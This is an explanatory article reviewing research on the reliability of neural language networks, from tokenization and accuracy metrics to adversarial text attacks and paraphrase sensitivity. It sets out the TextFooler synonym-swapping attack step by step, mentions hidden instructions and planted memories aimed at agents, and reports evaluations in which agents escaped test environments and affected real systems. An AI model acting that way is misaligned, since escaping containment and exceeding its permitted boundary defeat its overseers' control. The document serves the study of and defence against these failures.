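# The unreliability of neural networks for language, and the research on making them more reliable

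## What reliability means for a language network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets step by step from examples. Networks that process language sort complaints, translate contracts, summarise meetings and answer questions, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have brought them into daily use. Reliability is how dependably such a system does its intended job, over repeated use and under stated conditions. A very capable system can still be unreliable. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that general-purpose models excel in complex settings yet fail at simple tasks such as counting objects, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. The press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds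 that hallucinations, plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact, have become less common. Both findings can be true, since a system may improve on average while its user still cannot predict the next mistake.

### From text to output

A neural network works on numbers, so text has to be converted into numbers first. A small program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook for a course at Leiden University, shows three ways to split the sentence "Leiden is beautiful in summer." Splitting at spaces and punctuation gives six tokens, splitting into characters gives thirty, and splitting into subwords gives seven, because the tokenizer splits "Leiden" in two and keeps the common words whole. Using whole words requires a huge vocabulary, and the network can't represent words absent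 from its training data. Using single characters makes the sequence long, and each character means little alone. Current language models therefore use subwords. One common method, byte pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size, so "highest" may become "high" and "est". According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), developers fix the vocabulary before training begins. A misspelt word can therefore be split into very different tokens from the correct one.

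The network stores a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of values, for each numbered token in its vocabulary. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings, such as "coffee" and "tea", which both appear near "drink" and "brew". *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes how the vectors pass through a stack of transformer layers, which mix information from the earlier tokens into each later one. The last vector then yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

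Training adjusts the parameters so that these probabilities fit real text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of a network that has read "The quick brown fox" and spreads its probability for the next token over about 32,000 tokens. The training text continues with "jumps", so training should raise the probability of "jumps". The same step then repeats for the next word, "over". The error, or loss, at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the correct token. With natural logarithms, a *p* of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3 and a *p* of 0.5 a loss of about 0.7. The training program adds up the loss over all positions, works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the total, and moves the parameter slightly in that direction. Developers then usually continue with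 fine-tuning, which repeats the procedure on a smaller and better set of texts, such as questions with good answers. The loss measures agreement with the training text and has no separate term for truth or for the purposes of the person who will later use the system.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) lists 117 million parameters for GPT-1, 175 billion for GPT-3 and 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3. Nobody can predict how a network will handle a given sentence by reading that many parameters, so evidence about reliability comes mainly from watching what the network does.

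The behavior we can observe depends on the kind of output a network produces. Xiao and Zhu illustrate the difference with a comment from a travel website, "I love the food here. It's amazing!" A classifier gives the whole text one label. Its final layer computes a probability for each of the labels positive, negative and neutral, and the program outputs the most probable one. A language model generates text instead. The user can append "I'm" to the comment and have the model supply the next word, counting "happy" or "glad" as positive. The user can also instruct the model to choose one of the three labels. To produce a longer answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model and repeats. It can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the same question can get different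 answers.

A classifier with three labels can be wrong about a given comment in only two ways, while a generated answer of two hundred words can be wrong in any sentence, or accurate but irrelevant. An early error in the answer also becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

### Why accuracy is only an average

Developers usually measure a network's quality by its test accuracy, the share of correct answers it gives on texts with known answers that were kept out of training. Accuracy is an average, so systems with the same accuracy can fail in very different patterns. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a model that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks with one that fails on different tasks in each run.

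Suppose a firm receives 1,000 letters a month and can choose between two sorting systems, each 95% accurate. The predictable system misfiles every letter in Portuguese, which makes up 5% of the post, and nothing else. The erratic system has a 5% chance of misfiling any letter, regardless of its content. Either system misfiles about 50 letters a month. With the predictable system, the firm can give the Portuguese letters to a clerk who reads the language and leave the other 950 unchecked. With the erratic system, nothing about a letter shows whether it is likely to be misfiled. A clerk who checks 50 letters at random will find two or three mistakes, and would have to read all 1,000 to find every one. If the erratic system sorts the same letter ten times, the chance that it is right every time is only 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

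The erratic system has one advantage if its errors are independent from run to run, because the firm can then sort each letter three times and take the majority answer. At least two of the three runs will be wrong for fewer than 1% of letters, though this takes three times as much computation. Repeating runs doesn't help with the predictable system, which gives the same wrong answer each time. But the firm would need to test whether the erratic system's errors are independent, and paying a clerk to handle fifty letters may be cheap.

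The case for the predictable system also rests on two conditions. Somebody must have noticed the pattern, and Portuguese must remain 5% of the post. In a Lisbon office where nine letters in ten are Portuguese, the same system would be 10% accurate, while the erratic one would still manage 95%. For a user's own mix of tasks, the probability of failure is a weighted sum:

P(failure) = Σ *p*(*x*) · *f*(*x*)

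Here *p*(*x*) is the share of task *x* in the user's work and *f*(*x*) is the chance that the system fails on it. For the predictable system, *f* is 1 on Portuguese letters and 0 on all other tasks, while for the erratic system it is 0.05 on every task. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes the simplest form of this sum, in which *f* can only be 0 or 1, from safety-critical software engineering. Engineers in that field call the set of shares the operational profile. The shares in a test set may not match those in any user's work, a problem that *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) also stresses.

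How often a model answers correctly can depend heavily on which questions its users ask. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A hypothetical user whose questions resemble the first set nine times out of ten would get correct answers about 87% of the time, and one with the opposite mix about 59%. The reliability of ordinary software also depends on how it is used. An old study of nine large IBM products found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

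### Three requirements for a claim of reliability

A claim about reliability therefore needs more than a percentage. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply the methods of industrial reliability engineering to AI. They hold that such a claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions, and documented evidence.

Failure is hard to define. Pan and colleagues count wrong answers as failures, but also correct replies that breach somebody's privacy and correct conclusions reached through invalid reasoning. They count it as a success when a system detects that it has insufficient grounds for an answer and passes the case to a person. Zhao would have each reliability claim state whether handing a case over is acceptable. This seems the safer rule, because otherwise a system that hands over nearly everything could look reliable and be of little use.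 Measured reliability also depends on who judges the outputs. Human raters disagree, and language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers and their own, so a change of judge can be mistaken for a change in the system.

The operating conditions are the users, inputs and tools that a reliability claim covers. For example, a claim might cover English-speaking customers with billing questions and a system with access to this year's price list. The evidence comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and is no longer valid when those conditions change materially. Changing the model, rewording an instruction or updating the document collection therefore requires new tests of whatever the change affects.

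Zhao gives an example of a complete claim for a customer-support system. The firm accepts a particular version for billing disputes only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong billing advice. The threshold is hypothetical, but we can use it to calculate how much evidence such a claim requires. A run of 119 test conversations without a serious failure is enough, because a system that failed 2.5% of the time would have just under a 5% chance of passing 119 in a row. If one conversation fails, the test needs 188 conversations in total. Both figures assume that the conversations are independent, reflect the real mix of disputes and are graded correctly.

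Many public benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models, consist of hard cases chosen to expose weaknesses rather than to estimate how well a model will do in ordinary use. Their results can contribute to a claim of reliability, but only after somebody has argued that the test items are relevant to the intended use.

Researchers disagree about whether all three requirements can be met for current systems. Rabanser and colleagues study agents, programs in which a language model's output sets off actions such as refunds or changes to a database. They doubt that the classical definition of reliability, the probability of operation without failure for a specified period and under specified conditions, applies directly to agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, which makes "failure" ambiguous. It may also encounter web pages and requests that nobody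 listed in advance, and its surroundings keep changing. Zhao replies in effect that the definition still applies and only the modelling gets harder. That seems right for a billing helpline, since the firm can estimate from its records what customers ask, but the objection of Rabanser and colleagues has more force for a general assistant open to any request.

### Four dimensions of reliable behaviour

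They propose measuring properties of behaviour that can be observed now. They compared practice in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacture and process control, and found four concerns that recur under different names.

Consistency means giving the same outcome each time the same task is run. If an airline's assistant receives the same refund request five times, approving it three times and refusing it twice, it is inconsistent, and two customers in identical circumstances could get opposite answers.

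Robustness means keeping the correct output when the input changes in ways that should not matter. For example, a travel assistant is not robust if it books the right flight for "departing Friday morning" but searches the wrong date when another user writes "leaving on Friday AM".

Predictability is whether a user can tell in advance where a network will make errors. For example, a program might translate a lease and attach a confidence figure to each clause. If only half of the clauses marked 90% are translated correctly, the tenant cannot tell from the figures which clauses to take to a lawyer.

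Bounded harm, which Rabanser and colleagues call safety, means that failures are tolerable when they occur. A clumsy phrase in a chatbot's reply only slows the reader for a moment. Air Canada's chatbot did more harm when it wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He relied on this and bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, and a tribunal later ordered the airline to pay damages.

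Researchers differ on what the list should include. Pan and colleagues add two dimensions for systems that act or keep a memory: whether people can detect and reverse a failure, and whether they can audit and constrain the system over time. Zhao treats safety as a separate subject, because a system that often makes harmless errors is unreliable but not dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues themselves leave safety out of their overall score, because an average would hide a rare catastrophe. More of each dimension is also not always better. A brainstorming tool, for example, would be nearly useless if it were perfectly consistent and produced the same ideas every time.

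Rabanser and colleagues found that large gains in agents' accuracy came with only small gains in reliability. This is part of their answer to a more basic objection, that capable systems will become reliable on their own. They agree that a model that never erred would be consistent and could truthfully state full confidence every time, but say that current agents are far from error-free on realistic tasks. When a model still makes errors, their pattern matters, as the two sorting systems show.

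### The main kinds of failure

Most of the following appear in the catalogue of failure modes that Pan and colleagues compiled.

- A typing error, a synonym or a paraphrase changes the answer although the meaning has stayed the same.
- The network relies on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not the reason it is right.
- The texts met in use differ from the training data, in subject or dialect or simply in date, and accuracy drops.
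- The model hallucinates, for example by supplying a reference to a book that does not exist.
- The confidence that a system states does not match how often it is right.
- The same task, run again, ends differently.
- The steps of an argument contain an invented premise or an unjustified leap, even where the conclusion happens to be true.
- A reviewer, human or automatic, overlooks a mistake, and it remains in the finished work as a residual error.

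## What the reviews have covered since 2019

The first reviews of this research dealt mainly with one of these failures, answers that change when the wording changes. Most of their cases came from researchers who had changed the wording on purpose to fool a network. The literature was still small. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, a survey from 2020, found only three earlier reviews, one of them mostly about images. Reviewers have since widened the subject to failures that occur without anyone trying to cause them, and then to systems in which a language model is only one part.

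### Reliability as resistance to attack

Alshemali and Kalita (2020), in *Improving the Reliability of Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (natural language processing), treat reliability as resistance to attack. Their abstract describes adversarial examples, which are texts altered slightly to make a network err, as one of the main obstacles to using networks where safety is at stake. They classify the methods for producing such texts and review the defences. The abstract mentions no other kind of unreliability.

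*Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) formally defines a successful attack and a robust network. A network *F* gives a text *x* its correct label *y*. An attacker adds a perturbation ε, smaller than some limit δ, to produce a new text *x*′. The attack succeeds if *F*(*x*′) is no longer *y*, whereas a robust network still outputs *y*. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier labels "This film has a special place in my heart" positive, but labels it negative when "heart" is changed to "herat".

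The same definition applies to images, where researchers can measure ε as a change in pixel values. Text has no equally good measure. Replacing one word can preserve a sentence's meaning or reverse it, and the number of changed words is one in both cases. Wang and colleagues reprint an attack on a comment that a television film "still gives you an eerie feeling". The attacker changed "still gives" to "not gives", among other things, and the classifier switched its label. A human reader might have done the same, so it is doubtful that the classifier made a mistake.

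Wang and colleagues collected 47 papers on adversarial text up to the end of November 2019. One specialised in defence, three dealt with testing or verification, and the other 43 were about attacks. They could therefore compare attacks in detail but had few defences to compare. They think defence is harder, partly because so many different inputs can produce the output an attacker wants. They divide defences into those that detect altered texts, mainly spelling checkers, and those that strengthen the network, for instance by adding adversarial examples to its training data. They see little future in spelling checkers, which would miss an attack that replaced "runner" with "racer".

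Wang and colleagues also ran a small experiment for their review. They submitted adversarial texts from nine papers to ParallelDots, a commercial service that labels the sentiment of a text. The attack papers had reported success rates between 67% and 99% on two standard collections of texts, but ParallelDots classified most of the submitted texts correctly. One of the few it misclassified was "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", with "I" replaced by "Excellent". Wang and colleagues tried only one service and give no exact count, and the original researchers had designed the texts to fool other networks. An attacker who could query the service repeatedly and adjust the text after each reply would probably have done better. Even so, success rates in the laboratory are a poor guide to how often a product will fail.

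### From attacks to repairs

Wang and colleagues complained that researchers had no common benchmark and no adequate open-source toolbox for adversarial text. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) lists several datasets and toolkits, including a dataset of about 1.5 million altered texts and TextAttack, a software library with 16 methods of attack. The survey's table of methods that add adversarial examples to the training data has two dozen entries, whereas Wang and colleagues had found only one paper specialising in defence. This comparison overstates the growth in defences, because several of the attack papers in the older count also tried out a defence.

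Goyal and colleagues sort most defences into three families. Adversarial training trains the network on altered texts or altered word vectors. Perturbation control includes methods that find and correct alterations in an incoming text. Certification proves that no alteration from a defined set can change the output for a given input.

The reviews find serious limits in adversarial training, perturbation control and certification. Adversarial training protects a network only against the kinds of attack it met in training. Perturbation control mostly assumes that the attacker will use misspellings or synonyms. Certificates hold against every perturbation in a defined set, including those nobody has tried, but the methods that produce them work on small networks and do not scale to those in practical use.

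Researchers had also tested most of these defences on classifiers and very few on systems that write text. All fifteen certification methods in the survey's table apply to classifiers. These methods prove that a system's output stays the same, so they need a task in which it should stay the same. Summarisation doesn't meet this condition, because two summaries of one report can differ in every sentence and both be right.

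Another weakness is how studies measure defences. They typically report a network's accuracy under attack with and without the defence, and a weak attack makes any defence look strong. Goyal and colleagues call for measures of robustness itself. They also point out that nobody can tell whether the adversarial examples in a training set cover all the kinds that matter.

Reviews of deliberate attacks have continued to appear. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) provide a taxonomy for NIST, the American standards institute, so that later standards and guides can use common terms. It covers altered inputs, poisoned training data, breaches of privacy and abuse. In *Adversarial natural language processing*, Shaw, Ansari and Ekin (2025) also discuss the implications for policy, and observe that large language models have expanded the uses of NLP and increased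 its exposure to attackers.

### Failures that nobody provokes

Neural networks can fail even when no one is attacking them. *Robust Natural Language Processing* (2022) criticises earlier surveys as too narrow and treats attack as one of several dimensions of robustness. It examines how each stage of a system affects robustness, from converting text into vectors to choosing test data. It therefore also covers biased datasets, shortcuts and distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

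In one of its examples, researchers trained BERT, a language network from Google, to answer questions on one dataset, SQuAD. It scored 86.5% on test questions from the same source. (The measure, F1, penalises both missing and superfluous words in an answer.) On TriviaQA, a dataset in the same format, the same network scored 35.6%. The TriviaQA questions came from a different source, but nobody had tampered with them.

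The survey also describes CheckList, a testing method that pairs each linguistic ability, such as handling negation, with several types of test. CheckList exposed weaknesses in commercial products that had passed their makers' own tests, but it offers no way to fix these weaknesses.

Some of the survey's general conclusions are less well supported than its examples. It states, citing the CheckList paper, that about two-thirds of real-world NLP systems fail after deployment because they lack robustness. It doesn't define failure or give the number of systems, so the figure is weak evidence. It also concludes that training with certified bounds protects networks better than adversarial training or added data does. It bases this on one cited work, in which accuracy under word substitution was 36% after ordinary training and up to 87% after training with bounds. The survey doesn't settle whether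 training with bounds reduces accuracy on unaltered texts.

Other reviews in the same years each covered one part of the wider problem. *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* (Tan and colleagues, 2021) covers testing, *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2022) covers both natural and deliberate changes, and *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing* (Hu and colleagues, 2023) covers uncertainty.

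Generated text required a more basic change, because the 2019 definition compares a model's answer on an original text with its answer on an altered one. When a model invents a court case in reply to a plain question, there is no altered text. Such inventions are called hallucinations and have their own reviews. Pan and colleagues, whose work on reliability engineering supplied the three requirements for a reliability claim, cite *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* by Ji and colleagues (2023). For abstention, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person, they cite *Confidence as Control* by Li and colleagues (2026). That survey covers systems that use a model's confidence to decide, for instance, whether to look something up or hand the question to another model or a person.

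### Whole systems and the people around them

The reviews of adversarial text examine failures of the network itself. Pan and colleagues also consider the documents the network retrieves, its stored memory, the tools it can operate, its permissions and the people who supervise it. They describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, a technician accepts it, and somebody carries out the wrong repair. Each part may have worked as designed, and testing the model alone, with or without altered wording, would not have found the fault.

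One review sorts failures into four levels: technical components, the operating loop, conduct, and networks and governance. It illustrates all four with recent cybersecurity evaluations in which agents got out of their test environments and affected real systems. The agents' discovery of a way out was a failure of technical components. Their continuing past the intended boundary was a failure of the operating loop, which should have contained a check and a stopping rule. The unauthorised effects on real systems were a failure of conduct. The weak oversight of the evaluations was a failure of networks and governance, a level that also includes errors that spread from one agent to another.

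Pan and colleagues list twelve failure modes across these levels, each with typical causes, warning signs and controls. Sensitivity to small perturbations, the main subject of the reviews of 2019 and 2020, is one of the twelve. Most of the controls are quite unlike the early defences. Retraining is one repair among many, alongside source checks, narrower permissions, the ability to undo an action, and an independent gate that inspects each action and that the agent can't switch off.

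Human reviewers are a safeguard in this scheme, but they can also cause failures. They may not know when to escalate a case, or may trust the machine's output too readily (automation bias). Pan and colleagues therefore propose measuring how many dangerous actions supervision misses, how many sound actions it overrides, and how long human confirmation takes. They would start with tasks that a person confirms, such as finding records of similar past failures, and restrict irreversible actions until the controls have worked in real use.

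The perspective paper by Pan and colleagues takes its data from other fields: self-driving cars on public roads, an image classifier under attack, and a simulation of a car's perception systems. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Zoox's test cars left autonomous mode 0.593 times per thousand miles and Waymo's 0.083 times, although the totals were 58 for Zoox and 224 for Waymo. Pan and colleagues know of no comparable field record for language agents that reports failures relative to the amount of use, and a list of incidents can show how agents fail but not at what rate.

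The table compares the five reviews that best mark the change in scope.

| Review | Year | Failure covered | Classes of repair | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alshemali and Kalita | 2020 | Errors on adversarial examples | Defences against adversarial examples | The abstract names no unprovoked failure |
| Wang and colleagues | 2019 | Errors on adversarial examples | Detecting altered texts; strengthening the network; testing and verification | Few defences to compare and no common benchmark |
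| *Robust Natural Language Processing* | 2022 | Attack, shortcuts, biased data, distribution shift | Added data, adversarial training, learning several tasks together, certified bounds | No unified test across tasks |
| Goyal and colleagues | 2022 | Errors on adversarial examples | Adversarial training, perturbation control, certification | Little on generated text; certificates only for small networks |
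| Pan and colleagues | 2026 | Failures of components, operating loops, conduct and governance | Testing, monitoring, restricted permissions, human review, corrective action | No field data on language agents |

### The early focus in hindsight

The early reviewers were right that a model with high average accuracy can still make absurd mistakes, and they had a practical way to show it. When a tester changes a text without changing its meaning, the model's answer should stay the same. The tester can check this without knowing the right answer, so nobody has to grade thousands of new texts by hand. The difficulty is making sure that the meaning has stayed the same, as the "eerie feeling" example shows.

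They were also right to take attackers seriously, and language agents have made this more important. An agent that reads web pages and keeps a memory can encounter hidden instructions, false documents or planted memories, and Pan and colleagues list these attacks separately among their twelve modes. But the attacks have changed. A hidden instruction can consist of correctly spelled, ordinary words, so a spelling checker would not catch it and a certificate against synonym substitution would not cover it.

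The early work could not provide an estimate of how often a system fails in use. A successful attack identifies a text on which the system fails, but does not show how often such a text turns up. This may hardly matter for a spam filter, since spammers will keep sending whatever gets through. But a program that summarises a firm's meetings may never be given such a text, and still make errors every day on the firm's unusual product names. The firm would therefore learn very little from reviews confined to attacks, although the spam filter's owner would learn a good deal.

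The wider reviews fit the firm's problem better but are less precise. Any laboratory can apply the narrow 2019 definition and count the failures, but nobody can yet do the same for "weak oversight". Pan and colleagues themselves think the field now needs better records of failures more than another classification of them. Most of the recent agent studies they draw on are preprints that use simulated tasks or faults planted by the researchers.

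## Errors caused by small changes of wording

The output of a language network depends on the exact tokens it receives. Two words with the same meaning have similar vectors but rarely identical ones, so replacing one with the other changes the input to every later layer. Training does little to cancel the difference, because the loss doesn't require the network to treat a sentence and its paraphrase alike. For example, if the training data for a film review classifier contains "contrived" in hundreds of hostile reviews and "engineered" in hardly any, only "contrived" will push the classifier's score towards negative.

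A small change of wording usually shifts a model's probabilities without doing harm. If a classifier rates a review 95% likely to be negative, a rewording can lower that to 80% without changing the label. But at 52%, a slight shift is enough to change it, and several slight shifts in the same direction can change the label of a review that started far from 50%. When a model writes text, a small shift can likewise change which token it chooses at each step. If a rewording changes an early token, the model continues the rest of the answer from a different beginning.

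### What counts as a small change

Words are discrete, so text has no equivalent of a slight change in pixel values. Any change to a text alters at least one character that a reader can see. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore lists four possible requirements for an acceptable change: the text must keep its meaning, stay grammatical, keep nearly all the same characters, and give readers no reason to suspect tampering. The paper's example is Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" reverses the meaning. Changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the grammar but leaves the meaning clear, and changing "Shall I" to "Am I gonna" keeps the meaning but looks suspicious.

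The requirements depend on the purpose of the attack. A student who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, whereas people who share a pirated document don't mind visible alterations.

The formal definition replaces the numerical limit δ of the 2019 version with a set of allowed texts. Let *y*(*x*) be the true label of a text *x*, the one a competent reader would give it, and let *S*(*x*) be the set of all texts that meet the chosen requirements relative to *x*. Suppose the network *F* labels *x* correctly. An adversarial example is then any text *x*′ for which

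*x*′ ∈ *S*(*x*), *y*(*x*′) = *y*(*x*) and *F*(*x*′) ≠ *y*(*x*).

The network is robust at *x* if no such *x*′ exists. The condition on the true label is needed because a change can preserve the meaning and still alter the right answer. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into modern and early modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label.

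A program can compute a similarity score for two texts and observe the network's output, but only a human reader can establish the true label of the new text. Attack programs therefore assume that the new text has the same label as the original, and most of the dispute about their results comes from this assumption.

### How TextFooler finds its examples

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built TextFooler, a program that replaces words with synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. They tested it on news and sentiment classifiers, and on networks for textual entailment, which decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. TextFooler uses only the labels and probabilities that the network returns for each text, without access to the network's parameters.

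It begins by ranking the words. The program deletes one word at a time and records how far the probability of the correct label falls:

*I*(*w*) = *F*<sub>*y*</sub>(*x*) − *F*<sub>*y*</sub>(*x* without *w*)

If a classifier gives a review a 90% probability of being negative, and 60% after "contrived" is deleted, the importance of "contrived" is 0.30. If deleting a word changes the label, the program also adds the increase in the new label's probability to the word's importance. It skips words such as "the" and "when", since replacing them would make the sentence ungrammatical.

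TextFooler then starts with the most important word and collects up to 50 candidate synonyms, whose vectors must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that word's vector (the measure is 1 when two vectors point the same way). Jin and colleagues used word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart. In ordinary word vectors, opposites such as "good" and "bad" have similar vectors because they occur in similar surroundings. The program discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word. It inserts each remaining candidate into the sentence, uses a separate network to convert the old and new sentences into vectors, and discards the candidate if these are too far apart.

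The classifier then labels every version that is left. If any of them get a different label, TextFooler picks whichever of those is closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that most reduces the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word. One review sentence read "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." A classifier changed its label when "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances" and "totally" became "fully".

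The table shows what the attack did to BERT, the strongest network they tried, on 1,000 test texts from each dataset.

| Task and dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, MR (sentences from film reviews) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| Sentiment, IMDB (whole film reviews) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Sentiment, Yelp (service reviews) | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
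| Entailment, SNLI (based on image captions) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |
| Entailment, MultiNLI (mixed genres, matched test set) | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% |

An MR sentence has about 20 words, so the program typically changed three or four. The accuracies after the attack are worst cases, since a text counts as correct only if BERT classifies every version the program tries correctly. An attack took 166 queries on average for an MR sentence and 1,134 for an IMDB review. When Jin and colleagues had the program replace the same proportion of words but choose them at random, still picking the most damaging synonym for each, accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3%.

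The altered texts also often fail to fool networks other than the one they were made for. Other networks correctly labelled 75% to 90% of the IMDB reviews and 49% to 68% of the SNLI examples that had fooled the network under attack. This fits what Wang and colleagues found with ParallelDots.

### Whether the altered texts are valid

Jin and colleagues had people check 100 altered texts from MR and 100 from SNLI. People gave the altered and original versions the same label for 92% of the MR texts and 85% of the SNLI texts. They also rated each pair as similar (1 point), ambiguous (half a point) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91 for MR and 0.86 for SNLI. Jin and colleagues also reported some clear failures, such as a program changing "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". In entailment, replacing "kid" with "girl" can change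 the right answer, because a sentence about a running kid doesn't establish that a girl is running.

Morris and colleagues objected that the judges had been asked about similarity, and people may call two sentences similar just because they differ by a few words. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed 4, "agree", as the lowest acceptable average. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, an earlier program that also swaps synonyms, averaged 2.70. In one case TextFooler had turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's rating changed from positive to negative, and a human reader's might well change too. For half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the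 original.

They then kept TextFooler's search procedure but tightened its requirements. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences, values they chose from further studies with human judges, and added the grammar checker. The average rating for meaning rose to 4.18 on MR and 4.06 on IMDB, though on Yelp it stayed just short of the threshold at 3.94. The attack's success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which it finds a version that the network misclassifies. This rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp, and by at least 71 percentage points on all five datasets in the table. Dropping only the stricter word similarity brought it back up to between 53% and 87%, so most of TextFooler's success had depended on loose synonyms.

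Loose requirements had also distorted the comparison between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but when Morris and colleagues held both programs to the same requirements, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better, though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

These results don't show that BERT is robust. Requiring a sentence similarity of 0.98 presumably excludes many good paraphrases along with the bad ones, and the program only swaps single words. Morris and colleagues leave open how well BERT would classify careful paraphrases of whole sentences. The success rate of 10.6% still matters, because some of the remaining examples are trivial edits. For example, BERT classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" was changed to "films".

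The definition also requires only that the correct label stay the same, not the meaning. Changing "brilliant" to "good" alters a review's meaning, but the review is still positive. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people original reviews and reviews altered by nine attacks, and asked whether each was positive or negative. People gave the expected label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. The figure for two of the attacks, BAE and CLARE, was 55.4%, little better than chance. For TextFooler it was 85.9%, which is not significantly different from the figure for the originals.

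TextFooler did worse on naturalness. People suspected that a computer had altered 61.5% of its texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. The participants knew that some texts were altered, which probably made them more suspicious than ordinary readers, but this applied to the originals as well. Dyrmishi and colleagues used only short English reviews and chose equal numbers of heavily and lightly altered texts, so the exact percentages may not hold for other uses.

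TextFooler's examples therefore mostly keep their true label, at least for sentiment, but often change the meaning and read unnaturally. These flaws can weaken an attack that must also deceive a person. A phishing email full of odd synonyms, for example, may get past a filter but fail to fool its reader. An automatic system that no person supervises lacks this protection. Validity also matters for defences that train a network on such examples, because the network will learn wrong labels if the changes of wording have altered the true ones.

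### Paraphrase in current language models

Chatbot users often reword questions without meaning to cause an error. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much answers depend on wording. They took about 2,800 questions from four datasets: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, reworded each question several times, for example by reordering clauses or making the tone polite.

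Faghih and colleagues kept only rewordings that shared less than 80% of their words with the original and passed two checks of equivalence. In one, GPT-4.1-mini compared the two questions. In the other, an entailment classifier had to classify each question as following from the other. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 92% to 98% of the pairs they examined, depending on the dataset. Thirteen models answered all the wordings, always picking the most probable token so that random draws would not cause differences.

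Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, but individual answers were much less stable. GPT-4.1's answers received different grades under different wordings for 21% of the TruthfulQA questions and 30% of the SimpleQA questions. Answers on these two datasets were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know" also counts as a change. The smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, had the highest rate of changed grades, 48% on GSM8K.

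An average score can hide the effect of rewording. Qwen-3 1.7B answered 16.9% of TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording. When each question was instead given its most common grade across all wordings, the model was again correct on 16.9%. Yet the original grade and the most common grade differed on 23% of the questions. The model lost about a third of its correct answers and gained as many on other questions. The remaining changes were between wrong answers and declined ones.

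The next table compares a model's accuracy on the original wording with the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording and the share it answered correctly in at least one.

| Model and dataset | Original wording | Average over wordings | Every wording | At least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 49.2% |
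| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 55.8% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 17.4% | 7.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen-3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
| Qwen-3 32B with step-by-step reasoning, TruthfulQA | 81.8% | 80.3% | 69.8% | 87.6% |

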